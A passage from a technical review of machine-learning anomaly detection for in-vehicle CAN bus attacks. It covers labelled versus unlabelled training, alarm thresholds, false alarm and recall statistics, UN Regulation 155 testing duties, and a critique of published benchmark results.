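The median method without labels scored 0.365. At 1%, whether labels help depends on the method. DevNet scored far above that median, Deep SAD barely above it, and XGBoost well below it. By 10%, CatBoost had overtaken every specialised method.

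Tabular foundation models, networks trained in advance on many other tables, needed even fewer labels. With five labelled anomalies, one scored 0.641, against 0.578 for a leading specialised method. The specialised methods were competitive only with a single labelled anomaly. Neither benchmark covers CAN traffic as a sequence of messages, so it is uncertain how well the rankings would apply to vehicles.

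Yao and colleagues also found that labelled and unlabelled data work best together. A large amount of unlabelled data added little when only one anomaly was labelled, but with 50 labelled anomalies, increasing the unlabelled data to 1,000 observations raised some methods' scores by more than 0.40. Labelling normal data as anomalous did more harm than labelling anomalies as normal, and pseudo-labelling tends to make the more harmful error when attacks are rare.

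### When labels make a detector worse

Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues concluded that developers should always prefer the semi-supervised approach when some labels are available. Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, found cases where this advice fails. They compared Deep SAD with Deep SVDD, its normal-only counterpart, and measured recall separately for each type of anomaly. (Their paper calls Deep SAD "supervised" and Deep SVDD "semi-supervised".)

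One of their datasets records misuse of mobile-phone frequencies. After the model was trained with labels for one type of misuse that closely resembled normal signals, recall on that type and a similar one rose from almost zero to above 93%, but recall on two other types fell by more than 50%. An average over all types, like those in the main Deep SAD results, could have hidden that loss.

The harm depended on how close the labelled anomalies were to normal data. In a test with pictures of clothes, tops counted as normal. Labelled shirts, which look like tops, improved recall on pullovers but reduced it on some less similar items. Labelled sneakers raised recall on sneakers, sandals, boots and bags to at least 80% and left it roughly unchanged on the other types. Ye and colleagues suggest that anomalies close to normal data force larger changes in how the detector scores everything else.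 Using both shirts and sneakers improved recall on most types but still reduced it on trousers.

For a vehicle, this suggests that labelled floods would do little harm to the detector but might not help it find masquerades. Labelled masquerades of one signal could help it find similar forgeries but make it worse at finding others. None of the vehicle studies above compared recall on each attack type with and without the labels.

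Yao and colleagues found a related weakness when they trained detectors on obvious anomalies and tested them on a mix of familiar anomalies and new ones closer to normal data. Specialised methods such as DevNet performed best when every test anomaly was familiar, but fell behind tree-based classifiers and foundation models once a moderate share was new. On one dataset, DevNet gave the new anomalies scores near zero. The performance of a method that modelled only normal data stayed steady but low as the share of new anomalies grew.

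A manufacturer could guard against these losses by running a detector trained only on normal data alongside the one trained with labels, and raising an alarm when either flags something. The pair would catch every attack that either detector catches alone, but if each flags 1% of normal data, together they could flag up to 2%.

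## How are alarm thresholds set and detectors tested when attacks are few?

Engineers can set an alarm threshold using only data from normal driving, by deciding how many false alarms they will accept. Measuring how many attacks the detector misses requires attack data, so even a detector trained without labels needs some for testing. A detector that catches every attack in a small test of 33 recordings could still have a true miss rate of about 9%. False alarms matter just as much, because attacks are so rare in everyday driving that with a 1% false positive rate, false alarms would far outnumber real ones. UN rules require carmakers to detect attacks and test their defences, but set no minimum recall or maximum false alarm rate.

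### A threshold from normal scores

Developers usually set the threshold using normal recordings held out of training, because a model tends to give unusually low scores to data it was trained on. The detector scores the held-out recordings, and the developers place the threshold at a chosen quantile, the value below which a given share of the scores lie. With 10,000 held-out windows and a target false positive rate of 1%, the threshold goes between the 100th and 101st highest scores.

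Setting a threshold for a very low false-alarm rate takes a lot of data. The highest of 10,000 scores marks only the top 1 in 10,000, so those scores can't directly give a threshold for a rate of 1 in 100,000. One way to set it is to fit a curve to the scores and take the threshold from the curve. *Confidence‐driven weighted retraining for predicting safety‐critical failures in autonomous driving systems* (Stocco and Tonella, 2021) fits a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve for positive numbers, and uses its 95th percentile as the threshold. That point is well within the range of the data, but a threshold much farther out would depend mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

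The actual false positive rate can also differ from the target. Hegde and colleagues aimed to flag 1% of normal windows in their main tests, but they flagged 0.4% to 14.7% on Car-Hacking and 1.5% to 5.3% on ROAD. The attacks may explain part of the excess, because extra frames on the bus delay the normal ones around them.

### A threshold from the best F1

Another method is to pick the threshold that gives the highest F1 on labelled test data. Koltai and colleagues did this in their 2026 comparison for the detectors that produce scores. This is a reasonable way to compare detectors at their best, but a carmaker couldn't do it for an attack it had never recorded.

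The best threshold also depends on how common attacks are in the test. Suppose scores for normal windows follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and scores for attack windows follow a bell curve with the same spread but an average of 3. Every row of this table uses the same detector.

| Share of windows with attacks | Threshold with the best F1 | Recall | False positive rate |
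|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.45 | 94% | 7% |
| 1% | 2.78 | 59% | 0.3% |
| 1 in a million | 4.8 | 4% | 0.00008% |

If a developer tuned this detector on a test set in which half the examples were attacks, they would report excellent recall, but the threshold would be unusable on the road.

Koltai and colleagues also tried quantile thresholds for CANet, which reconstructs signals from a memory of each identifier. With these thresholds, its F1 was 8% to 9% on ROAD, compared with 15.6% in their main results, and 1% to 6% on CrySyS, compared with 30.8%. The two sets of figures may not be strictly comparable, but they suggest how far a detector's F1 can fall when its threshold is no longer chosen using attack labels.

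Stricter quantiles hardly reduced false alarms. In one setting on ROAD, moving from the 95th percentile to the 99.9th lowered the false positive rate only from 26% to 22%. Koltai and colleagues don't explain why. The normal traffic in the test probably differed from the traffic used to set the limits. False alarms adding up across many signals can't account for the 22% rate, since even 100 independent signals at 0.1% each would flag only about 10% of normal data.

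Some researchers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUC, which summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. Calculating the AUC still requires labelled attacks, and a detector running in a car needs one specific threshold.

### False alarms per hour

A false positive rate that looks low as a percentage can still mean frequent false alarms for a driver. A detector that makes one decision a second makes 3,600 an hour, so a 1% false positive rate means 36 false alarms an hour.

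Now suppose that one second in a million contains an attack and the detector catches them all. If π is the share of seconds with an attack, R the recall and F the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

With π = 0.000001, R = 1 and F = 0.01, precision is about 0.0001, so only about one alarm in 10,000 is real even though the detector never misses an attack.

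Reducing false alarms to one per 1,000 hours would mean allowing only one in every 3.6 million decisions. If attacks were as common as before, 78% of alarms would then be real. A manufacturer with a million cars, each driven for an hour a day, would still have about 1,000 false alarms to investigate daily.

One way to reduce false alarms is to raise an alarm only after several flagged seconds in a row. If each second had an independent 1% chance of being falsely flagged, three in a row would occur about once in a million seconds, or every 280 hours. In practice, false flags cluster, because a steep hill or a gravel road can produce unusual readings for minutes at a time. Requiring three in a row would therefore prevent fewer false alarms than if the flags were independent, and it would delay every real alarm by two seconds.

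Researchers often leave out the figures needed for this calculation. Solaas and colleagues found that only 33 of the studies they reviewed reported the false positive rate, while 21 relied on accuracy alone, which is almost uninformative when attacks are this rare. They also note that none of the detectors had been tested in the real world, so the studies provide no false alarm counts from months of ordinary use.

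Solaas and colleagues argue that catching as many attacks as possible should be the highest priority in evaluation, but CANet's designers wanted practically no false alarms in a production car. Which goal matters more depends on what an alarm triggers. A false entry in a log does almost no harm, while a false alarm that makes a car brake on a motorway could cause a crash. A manufacturer could use two thresholds, a low one for recording data and a much higher one for intervening.

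### When normal driving changes

A threshold becomes less reliable as driving departs from the normal data used to set it. Winter tyres, a software update or a new driver can shift the detector's scores. Engineers call a lasting change of this kind drift.

Drift has the greatest relative effect on the strictest thresholds. Suppose normal scores follow a bell curve and an engineer sets the threshold five standard deviations above the average. At one decision a second, this gives about one false alarm per 1,000 hours. If the average then rises by half a standard deviation, false alarms come every 82 hours. If it rises by a full standard deviation, they come every nine hours, a 110-fold increase. The same rise of one standard deviation would increase a 1% false positive rate only about ninefold.

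Retraining on recent driving can bring the rate down. Stocco and Tonella tested this in a driving simulator, using an autoencoder that monitors camera images to predict when a self-driving car will crash or leave the road. The aim was to predict driving failures and had nothing to do with attacks, but the monitor is trained only on normal data, like many attack detectors. The framework works in four steps:

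1. The autoencoder rebuilds each camera image, and an alarm follows if the error exceeds the threshold.
2. If the car is nevertheless driving well, the framework stores the image as a likely false alarm. It judges the driving either by the car's distance from the centre of the road or by the driving network's uncertainty.
3. The autoencoder trains again, with more weight on the images it rebuilt badly.
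4. The framework calculates a new threshold from the new errors.

In the best configuration, likely false alarms fell from an average of 149 per track to 3. Part of this drop arises because Stocco and Tonella kept the old threshold for the comparison, and extra training tends to reduce errors in general. A new threshold at the 95th percentile of the new normal errors would again put about 5% of them above it. The AUC for predicting failures in rain, which rose from 0.84 to 0.95, is better evidence because it doesn't depend on a threshold.

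The false alarm test was also run in the same sunny weather as the original training. It therefore shows that retraining can fill gaps in the first training set, which is easier than adapting to a new season.

Retraining can make a model worse at tasks it previously did well, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Stocco and Tonella measured how much the autoencoder's errors changed on images it had originally rebuilt well. In the best configuration, weighting changed these errors about a fifth less than their earlier method did, which duplicated the false-alarm images and discarded some of the others.

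The second step would be risky for an attack detector, because a car can drive normally during the early stages of an attack or while someone forges its coolant temperature readings. The framework would then store the attack as a false alarm and train the detector to accept it.

### The limit on recall

Testing on a few attacks can't establish a high recall, even if the detector catches every one. Let m be the true miss rate. If n attacks are independent, the probability of missing none of them is

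(1 − m)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound on m is the value that makes this probability 5%, since a higher miss rate would produce a perfect score less than one time in twenty. Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − m) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When m is small, ln(1 − m) is close to −m, so

m ≈ 3/n

ROAD has 33 attack recordings. Even if a detector caught the attack in all of them, its true miss rate could be as high as 8.7% at 95% confidence. Showing at the same confidence that recall is at least 99% would take about 300 independent attacks with no misses. A single miss in n attacks raises the upper bound on the miss rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

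Results for individual types of attack are even less certain. Hegde and colleagues report a recall of 1.000 on ROAD's false wheel speeds, but from only three captures. The approximation is inaccurate for so few captures, and the exact formula gives an upper limit of 63% on the miss rate. For the coolant attack, which has one capture, the limit is 95%.

Frames or windows from one capture come from the same car, drive and forgery, so a detector that catches the first will probably catch the rest. If a capture contained 10,000 forged frames and the detector caught them all, counting each frame as a test would give a 3/n upper bound of 0.03% on the miss rate. That bound would indicate how reliably the detector would catch the same attack again under those conditions, but we could infer little from it about other attacks.

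A detector's results can vary widely between captures. Hegde and colleagues' detector had an average recall of 34% on ROAD's three captures of random messages, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points. In Koltai and colleagues' tests, one version of CANet caught everything in some of ROAD's attack captures and failed on others. On CrySyS, its overall recall was low but reached 75% in some captures.

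Even captures may not be independent. ROAD's masquerades are edited copies of other attacks in the same dataset, so the 33 captures contain fewer than 33 separate experiments. Car-Hacking has 300 injection bursts for each attack type, each lasting three to five seconds, but every burst of a given type repeats much the same attack on one car. The bursts therefore don't support the 1% bound that 300 independent attacks would.

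The bound also assumes that future attacks resemble the test attacks. Someone who knows how a detector works can choose an attack it is likely to miss, and even many successful tests on older attacks can't rule this out. Koltai and colleagues describe testing against attackers who adapt as an open, little-studied problem.

The same formula applies to false alarms, for which data is much easier to collect. To show that a detector raises no more than one false alarm per 1,000 hours, an engineer needs about 3,000 hours of normal driving without a false alarm. ROAD has only about three hours of normal traffic, so even a detector that raised no false alarms on it could be shown only to have a rate below about one an hour.

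### Detection delay

A detector may catch an attack too late to be useful. Detection delay, which Solaas and colleagues call detection latency, is the time from the start of an anomaly until the detector flags it. Only 18 of the 203 studies reported it, and their figures ranged from 0.06 to 6,000 milliseconds. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 180 metres in 6,000 milliseconds.

The shortest figure, 0.06 milliseconds, is probably only the computing time for each decision. It comes from a detector tested on the Car-Hacking dataset. A full frame takes more than 0.2 milliseconds to cross a CAN bus at the common speed of 500,000 bits a second, and a detector can't judge a message's contents before they arrive.

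Window length adds to the detection delay, on top of computing time. Koltai and colleagues used one-second windows, which hold about 1,600 messages, and report that researchers commonly use windows of a few milliseconds to about three seconds. If the detector scores a one-second window only when it ends, an attack that begins just after the window opens goes unexamined for nearly a second. Overlapping windows reduce the wait, but the first few forged messages may still be too small a part of the window to change its score.

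Longer windows can also make false alarms impossible to measure. When windows are longer than a second, the Volvo recordings that Koltai and colleagues used contain no normal windows to test on.

A detector's average delay is hard to interpret without its recall. If a detector catches obvious attacks immediately but misses all the gradual ones, its average delay over the attacks it caught will be short. Stocco and Tonella avoided this problem by fixing the deadline and measuring recall. They counted an alarm only if it came in a set period before the car failed, and their main results use three seconds. For attacks, the equivalent would be the share that a detector catches while the car can still stop safely.

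### Proxy labels

When real labels are missing, researchers sometimes use proxy labels, which come from simple rules instead of known events. In *Unsupervised Learning for Detection of Rare Driving Scenarios*, Le, Manhardt and colleagues (2025) used proxy labels to test a detector on 100 hours of driving on public roads in Europe. The detector was meant to find hazardous or unusual scenes, not attacks.

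The drives were divided into six-second windows, each described by features such as the relative change in speed, the weather, lane keeping and the risk of a collision. Rules then marked a window as anomalous if, for example, the speed changed sharply on a wet road or the sensors registered heavy rain on a dry road. This produced 550 proxy anomalies, about 2% of the dataset.

The detector, Deep Isolation Forest, passes the data through neural networks with random weights, then makes random cuts as an ordinary isolation forest does. Of its 100 highest-scoring windows, 84 were proxy anomalies, compared with 65 for an ordinary isolation forest. A random selection of 100 windows contained 12, although only about two would be expected if the rules mark 2% of the data.

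The rules use the same features as the detector, so a high score shows that the detector finds extreme values and strange combinations that the rules could already find. The other 16 windows could be false alarms or real hazards that the rules missed, and proxy labels can't distinguish the two. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their rules don't cover every anomaly and may introduce bias. They also watched video from some of the highest-scoring windows and found scenes such as hard braking after another car changed lanes without signalling.

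Video would be less helpful for checking attacks, since a forged message may have no visible effect. A rule that marked impossible speeds as attacks would label only clumsy forgeries, so a detector could match its labels perfectly and still miss every careful forgery. Such proxy labels are more useful for choosing which recordings an expert should examine first.

### What UN rules require of carmakers

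The main international rules are in the Official Journal of the European Union's text of *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025). A manufacturer must satisfy them before an approval authority will approve a new type of vehicle. They impose several duties that bear on attack detection:

- **Detection.** The vehicle type must have measures to detect and prevent cyberattacks, and must provide data that allows investigators to analyse them afterwards.
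- **Testing.** Before approval, the manufacturer must carry out "appropriate and sufficient testing" to verify that its security measures work. The authority must refuse approval if it hasn't.
- **Monitoring.** The manufacturer must monitor continually for attacks, including in cars already on the road, and must be able to detect them from vehicle data and logs.
- **Reporting.** At least once a year, the manufacturer must report what its monitoring found, including new attacks, and confirm that its defences still work.

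An annex lists threats that every manufacturer must consider in its risk assessment, including false satellite-navigation messages, malicious CAN messages and flooding of the CAN bus. The annex doesn't name lidar, though a broad entry on interference with "short range wireless systems or sensors" might cover it.

The required defences differ by threat. For floods, the manufacturer must use measures to detect and recover from the attack. For malicious CAN messages, detection measures only "should be considered". For false satellite messages, the vehicle must verify that messages are authentic and unaltered, which requires authentication more than anomaly detection. For falsified driving data, the annex suggests comparing different sources of information, as many spoofing detectors do. If a listed defence is unsuitable or insufficient for a risk, the manufacturer must use another.

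The regulation doesn't require testing a detector against every known attack. It names no datasets and sets no minimum recall, maximum false alarm rate or maximum detection delay. A detector trained only on normal driving is acceptable in principle. But it is hard to see how a manufacturer could verify that a detector catches flooding attacks without staging one, so the general duty to test probably requires testing with known attacks, at least for the threats that matter most to a vehicle.

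The approval authority or its technical service must also test a vehicle to check that the manufacturer has implemented the defences it documented. The tests cover a sample of the risks, focusing on those rated high in the risk assessment. Ministero delle Infrastrutture e della Mobilità Sostenibili's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2022), the Italian authority's account of its methods, allows at most three days for the on-site assessment and two for repeating tests on the vehicle. Assessors give each item 0, 1 or 2 points, and the vehicle passes only if the average is at least 1.7, no item scores zero and the results of the repeated tests are satisfactory.

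Two days may be enough to confirm that a defence exists and responds to a staged attack, but it is far too short to measure rare errors. Even if the car drove for all 48 hours without a false alarm, that would show only that false alarms come no more often than about once every 16 hours.

Approval authorities must share their methods and minimum performance levels with one another through a database, so some may apply numerical limits that the regulation itself lacks. The UK's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, notes in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that the regulation's requirements map closely to ISO/SAE 21434, an industry standard for vehicle cybersecurity.

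The monitoring duty could eventually ease the shortage of labels. Manufacturers now have to collect data that helps them recognise and investigate attacks on customers' cars, the kind of data researchers have lacked. But the regulation requires them to report their findings to the authorities, not to release the recordings.

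## How do supervised detectors compare on known and on new attacks?

Supervised detectors can find attacks like the ones they trained on very well, but they often miss new ones and can raise a huge number of false alarms on an unfamiliar car. In one part of the can-train-and-test benchmark, a classifier found 80% of the frames from known attacks and 2% of those from new attacks, but in another part the same kind of classifier found both about equally often.

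### What attack labels add

One advantage of a supervised detector is that it can identify the type of attack, which helps in choosing a response. A car might block an unfamiliar identifier during a flood of messages, but stop relying on the reported gear if someone is forging gear messages. Althunayyan and colleagues reviewed 38 studies of known-attack detectors, 18 of which tested a detector that distinguishes between types of attack.

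A supervised detector can also place its boundary where attacks and normal data meet. Suppose a message normally arrives every 10 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 1 millisecond, and a known attack shortens the average gap to 7 milliseconds with the same spread. Both sets of gaps follow bell curves, and each detector is allowed to flag 1% of normal gaps. A one-class detector learns only from normal data, so it treats short and long gaps alike. It flags gaps below 7.42 or above 12.58 milliseconds and finds 66% of the attack gaps. A classifier that has learned from the attack can flag only short gaps, so it can raise the lower threshold to 7.67 milliseconds and find 75%.

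Now suppose a new attack delays the message, so the average gap is 14 milliseconds. The one-class detector flags 92% of these gaps. The classifier flags almost none, because a long gap resembles the known attack even less than a normal gap does.

Classifiers that name the type of attack have a similar weakness. Many give each class a probability, and the probabilities must add up to 1. If the only classes are "normal", "flood" and "forged gear", such a classifier has to give a new attack one of those labels, sometimes with a high probability.

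A detector trained on known attacks may catch a new attack that shares a feature with one of them. For example, one attack in can-train-and-test steps through every possible identifier in turn. A classifier trained on frames with random identifiers might catch it, since both attacks use identifiers that the car never sends. Althunayyan and colleagues conclude that none of the known-attack detectors they reviewed can detect new attacks, but this is too strong as a general rule. An attacker who can experiment with a classifier may also find ways to disguise a known attack.

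### Scores that hid complete failures

Lampe and Meng divided their benchmark into four sub-datasets. Each has one training set and four test sets, one for each combination of known or new vehicle and known or new attacks. They tested 18 supervised and unsupervised models and published each model's results at the settings that gave its highest F1.

The published F1 scores are hard to compare because they are of two kinds. For some models, such as the random forest, F1 measures how well the model finds attacks. For others, it is an average over normal and attack frames, weighted by the number of frames in each class. The same weighting makes "recall" equal to accuracy. If N₀ is the number of normal frames, N₁ the number of attack frames and N their total, the weighted recall is

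(N₀/N)·(TN/N₀) + (N₁/N)·(TP/N₁) = (TN + TP)/N

where TN is the number of normal frames that the model passes and TP the number of attack frames that it flags. Nearly all the frames are normal, so a model can score highly without finding a single attack.

BIRCH, a clustering method, flagged no attack frames in any of its 16 tests. It still had the best F1 of any model on two of the four tests in the first sub-dataset, including 0.9984 on new attacks against a new vehicle. On one test in the fourth sub-dataset, BIRCH and a linear support vector machine both labelled every frame as normal, but BIRCH received an F1 of 0.968 and the support vector machine received 0.

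In the first sub-dataset, average F1 across models was 0.50 for known attacks on a known vehicle, 0.42 when only the vehicle was new, 0.46 when only the attacks were new and 0.45 when both were new. Lampe and Meng inferred that new vehicles might be harder for detectors than new attacks. The averages are poor evidence for this because they mix the two kinds of score. The raw counts of hits and false alarms in the appendix allow a better comparison.

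### Results by vehicle and attack

The table shows results for the random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. Each cell gives the share of attack frames the classifier flagged, with the share of normal frames it flagged in brackets.

| Sub-dataset | Known vehicle, known attacks | New vehicle, known attacks | Known vehicle, new attacks | New vehicle, new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
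| 1 | 0.08% (0.1%) | 0% (0.3%) | 0.04% (0%) | 0.01% (0.01%) |
| 2 | 54.6% (0.04%) | 39.7% (28.2%) | 99.8% (20.2%) | 83.3% (33.2%) |
| 3 | 80.2% (under 0.01%) | 34.9% (17.1%) | 2.1% (0.4%) | 4.8% (16.8%) |
| 4 | 29.6% (under 0.01%) | 15.0% (19.6%) | 28.2% (under 0.01%) | 29.9% (21.1%) |

Results on the third sub-dataset fit the usual expectation that supervised detectors fail on new attacks. On the fourth, performance on a known vehicle was almost as good for new attacks as for known ones. On the first, the random forest missed nearly all the known attacks too, so we can't tell what difference new attacks made.

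The random forest found 99.8% of the attack frames in the second sub-dataset, but only about 1% of the alarms in that test were real. Two other tree-based methods found exactly the same number of attack frames, 28,741 out of 28,791. All three probably relied on a feature that these attacks shared with attacks in the training data, but that many normal frames also had.

The random forest did worse than random guessing in the third sub-dataset when both the vehicle and the attacks were new. It flagged a smaller share of attack frames than of normal frames.

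Some attack frames were bound to be hard to detect, even for a detector trained on the same attack. Lampe and Meng sometimes forged a speed of 61 or 62 miles per hour when the car was travelling at 60, and they note that spoofed frames may match legitimate ones exactly. A detector that classifies frames one at a time can't tell identical frames apart. Statistics over a longer window might expose the attack, but the labelled files give only each frame's time, identifier and payload.

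### The same recordings with different training

Several test sets contain exactly the same numbers of normal and attack frames as test sets in another sub-dataset. They are almost certainly the same recordings, used once to test a detector trained on that vehicle and once to test a detector that wasn't. This allows detectors with different training to be compared on the same traffic. The table again shows results for the random forest.

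| Attack frames in the recordings | Training data included | Attack frames flagged | Normal frames flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 149,222 | The vehicle and the attacks | 29.6% | 102 |
| 149,222 | Neither | 4.8% | 1,133,941 |
| 153,918 | Only the vehicle | 28.2% | 116 |
| 153,918 | Only the attacks | 34.9% | 1,142,694 |
| 13,799 | The vehicle and the attacks | 54.6% | 5,008 |
| 13,799 | Neither | 0.01% | 1,792 |

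In the middle two rows, training on the attacks but not the vehicle gave slightly higher recall than training on the vehicle but not the attacks. It also produced almost 10,000 times as many false alarms. Normal recordings from the right car may therefore be more useful to a manufacturer than attack recordings from another car. The training sets also differed in size and in their mix of attacks, so the vehicle may not explain the whole difference.

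These counts partly support Lampe and Meng's suspicion about new vehicles. In all three sub-datasets where the random forest could detect known attacks, a new vehicle lowered recall and sharply increased false alarms. New attacks greatly lowered recall in only one of the three.

Detectors trained only on normal data also have trouble with new vehicles, as Hegde and colleagues found when they moved theirs between cars. Results for new attacks depend heavily on which attacks the researchers withhold from training. Kim and colleagues' detector did well on withheld attacks, but these closely resembled the known ones.

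### Label-free methods on the new attacks

The benchmark also tests whether methods that don't use labels catch the new attacks that classifiers miss. One of them, the local outlier factor, flags a frame when the data around it is much sparser than the data around its nearest neighbours. The appendix numbers the sub-datasets differently for this method, so the table below puts its results in the order that the frame totals imply. All results are for new attacks on a known vehicle, with false positive rates in brackets.

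| Method | Sub-dataset 1 | Sub-dataset 2 | Sub-dataset 3 | Sub-dataset 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (supervised) | 0.04% (0%) | 99.8% (20.2%) | 2.1% (0.4%) | 28.2% (under 0.01%) |
| Neural network (supervised) | 0.05% (0.02%) | 0.07% (3.3%) | 0.08% (under 0.01%) | 17.2% (0.06%) |
| Local outlier factor | 54.5% (8.0%) | 0.2% (4.8%) | 22.5% (6.0%) | 12.0% (9.3%) |
| Isolation forest | 4.6% (0.08%) | 0% (under 0.01%) | 0% (0.08%) | 0.3% (0.1%) |

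In the first and third sub-datasets, the local outlier factor found many of the new attacks that both supervised methods missed. It did worse than random guessing in the second and only slightly better than random guessing in the fourth. It also flagged 4.8% to 9.3% of normal frames, which is far too many false alarms for a driver, and 45% to 84% on new vehicles.

Lampe and Meng list the isolation forest as supervised, although it splits the data without using labels. They set it to treat only 0.1% of the training data as anomalous, which may explain some of its low recall. With a looser threshold, it would have found more attacks and raised more false alarms.

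Clustering had a different problem, because it can split traffic into two groups without labels but can't identify which group contains the attacks. In one test, two versions of k-means, a method that sorts data into a chosen number of groups, apparently divided the normal traffic in the same way. One treated the larger group as attacks and flagged 7,471,271 normal frames, while the other treated the smaller group as attacks and flagged the remaining 942,015.

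Lampe and Meng have no results for the one-class support vector machine, the most relevant comparison, because it had not finished after six days. An ordinary support vector machine finished on the first sub-dataset, but it took about 3.5 milliseconds to classify each frame on one processor. A new frame arrives about every 0.43 milliseconds on a bus like the one in the ROAD recordings.

The benchmark compares classifiers with fairly basic label-free methods. It includes no autoencoders or detectors like CANShield, which compare related signals over time, and no true masquerade attacks. Lampe and Meng did not tune the models rigorously or separate the results by type of attack.

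### Recognising the recording instead of the attack

A classifier can score close to 100% by recognising how a dataset was made, which researchers call shortcut learning. Suppose a team records normal driving on 12 September and attacks on 13 September. A classifier that receives the timestamps can separate the two perfectly by checking the date, but the date won't help it detect attacks on later days.

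Lampe and Meng removed this clue by making every recording start on 1 January 2022 without changing the time between frames, but the time since the start of a recording could still be a clue. If the researchers usually waited a minute before attacking, a classifier that received the time could learn to flag everything after the first minute.

Detectors can take a larger shortcut on the Car-Hacking dataset, because the car was moving in the normal recordings and parked during the attacks. Even without that difference, a crude rule scores above 0.99 on all the dataset's attacks. Yet 22 of the 38 known-attack studies that Althunayyan and colleagues reviewed used this dataset, and only one used ROAD. Their finding that supervised detectors have high accuracy and few false alarms is therefore based largely on an easy test.

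Splitting data at random can create another shortcut. Two frames sent a few milliseconds apart may be nearly identical, so a classifier trained on one will easily recognise the other in the test set. This probably inflated the original scores of GPS-IDS, the satellite-spoofing detector.

Researchers can look for shortcuts by withholding whole recordings, vehicles or attack types from training. They can also remove a feature that the attack shouldn't affect and retrain the classifier. If its score then falls sharply, the classifier was probably recognising something other than the attack.

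### Recent classifiers of false position reports

Some recent supervised work aims to detect vehicles that broadcast false positions to other vehicles. In *Ensemble Learning Framework for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Nazat, Alayed and colleagues (2025) compared 11 ensemble methods, which combine several models, with four single classifiers. Their main dataset, VeReMi, contains simulated vehicle messages, some of which report a position that is fixed, random or shifted from the true position. They used 993,834 messages, about two thirds of them normal.

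The best ensembles had an accuracy of 80% and an F1 of 0.86, but the F1 seems to measure how well they recognised normal messages. One ensemble had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.68. If those figures referred to attacks, its accuracy would be about 84%, which is higher than the best accuracy Nazat and colleagues report. The figures are consistent if they refer to normal messages. If so, the best ensembles found about 63% of the false messages and wrongly flagged about 11% of the normal ones.

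Identifying the specific attack was harder, with a best accuracy of 72%, compared with 67% for a rule that labels every message normal. Two of the single classifiers also scored 67%, with a recall of 1.00, which suggests that they labelled nearly every message normal.

The classifiers received only the position and speed in each message, which limited what they could learn. If an attacker always reports the same false position, a classifier can memorise those coordinates, but it won't recognise another attacker who chooses a different position. A position shifted by a few hundred metres may look ordinary without an earlier message to compare it with.

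One ensemble also had perfect scores on a second, smaller dataset of simulated sensor readings. In this dataset, normal behaviour is defined by a preset range for each of ten readings. Decision trees are well suited to finding such limits, so the perfect scores may show only that the ensemble learned the rule used to label the data. The published scores also don't quite fit the description of the data, which says that half the records are anomalies. A neural network with precision and recall of 0.93 would then have an accuracy of 93%, but the reported accuracy is 89%.

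Nazat and colleagues classify known deviations and leave new ones to future work. They report in the abstract that the ensembles reduced false alarms, but in the introduction that the ensembles increased them.

*Online-Tuned Fuzzy Pre-Filtering with an Attention BiLSTM for Misbehavior Detection* (Aldahlan, 2026) analysed sequences of messages instead of single ones. The detector gives each vehicle a suspicion score based on adjustable rules, then passes the score and other features to a neural network that reads the sequence in both directions. In simulation, its F1 averaged 0.964 over five types of false position.

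When Aldahlan retrained the detector on VeReMi using only features of the vehicles' reported movement, F1 was close to 1.0 for four of the attack types and 0 for the fifth. The fifth attack adds a constant offset b to every position. If pₜ is the true position at time t, the reported movement between two messages is

(pₜ + b) − (pₜ₋₁ + b) = pₜ − pₜ₋₁

The offset cancels out, so the reported speed, acceleration and heading remain consistent with the positions. The training data included labelled examples of this attack, but labels can't help if the attack leaves no trace in the features. A one-class detector using the same features would miss it too.

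The original detector found the constant offset, with an F1 of 0.96, by using features of how messages travel through the network. In tests on random position offsets, removing a feature based on a message's "time to live", a counter that limits how far it can travel, lowered F1 by 0.227. Removing the check on whether the position was plausible lowered it by only 0.0004, even though the attack falsifies positions. The classifier may therefore have learned how the simulator generates attackers' network traffic rather than how to recognise false positions.

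A second simulated test, using a more detailed network simulator, gave a somewhat reassuring F1 of 0.986, but Aldahlan acknowledges that real network traffic could give different results. The detector needs labelled attacks for training, and none of the tests withheld an attack type from training.

### Combining a classifier with a one-class detector

A combined detector can use a classifier for known attacks and a one-class detector for everything else. Althunayyan and colleagues found 38 studies of detectors for known attacks only, 27 for new attacks only, and 11 for both.

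In the simplest arrangement, the classifier runs first and labels each attack it detects by type. Traffic it classifies as normal goes to the one-class detector, which can flag it as an "unknown" attack. The combined recall is at least the higher of the two models' recalls and at most their sum, and the same limits apply to the false positive rate.

In the benchmark's third sub-dataset, the random forest found 2.1% of new attack frames on a known vehicle and the local outlier factor found 22.5%. If a frame were flagged whenever either detector flagged it, they would find between 22.5% and 24.6% of these attack frames. The false positive rate would rise from 0.4% with the random forest alone to between 6.0% and 6.4%.

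The drawback of combining the two detectors is even clearer in the test with known attacks. The random forest flagged only 29 of 8.4 million normal frames, while the local outlier factor flagged 552,374. Together, they would at least match the random forest's recall of 80.2%, but precision would fall from almost 100% to about 20%.

The benefit also varies by sub-dataset. In the first, recall on new attacks would rise from practically zero to about 55%, but 8% of normal frames would be flagged. In the second, the random forest already found 99.8% of the new attack frames, so the local outlier factor could add almost nothing except false alarms. A one-class detector with fewer false alarms would make the combination more practical.

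Althunayyan and colleagues describe two detectors, one by Chougule and colleagues and one by Rangsikunpum and colleagues, that work in two stages. The first stage looks for any attack, and the second identifies its type. The second stage runs only after an alarm, which saves computing time. But both stages train on labelled attacks, so the first may miss a new attack, and the second would then never check it.

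Putting a one-class detector first would avoid that dependence on labels, but it could miss known attacks. With the local outlier factor as the first stage in the third sub-dataset, the system would find at most 45.2% of the known attack frames, because the rest would never reach the random forest.

A manufacturer could also have the car react immediately when the classifier recognises a known attack with high confidence, but only save the recording when the one-class detector finds something unfamiliar. An engineer could then examine the recording and, if it contained an attack, add it to the classifier's training data. This arrangement would keep most false alarms away from the driver, but it would not stop a new attack in progress.

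## What is lost when a safety review leaves supervised methods out?

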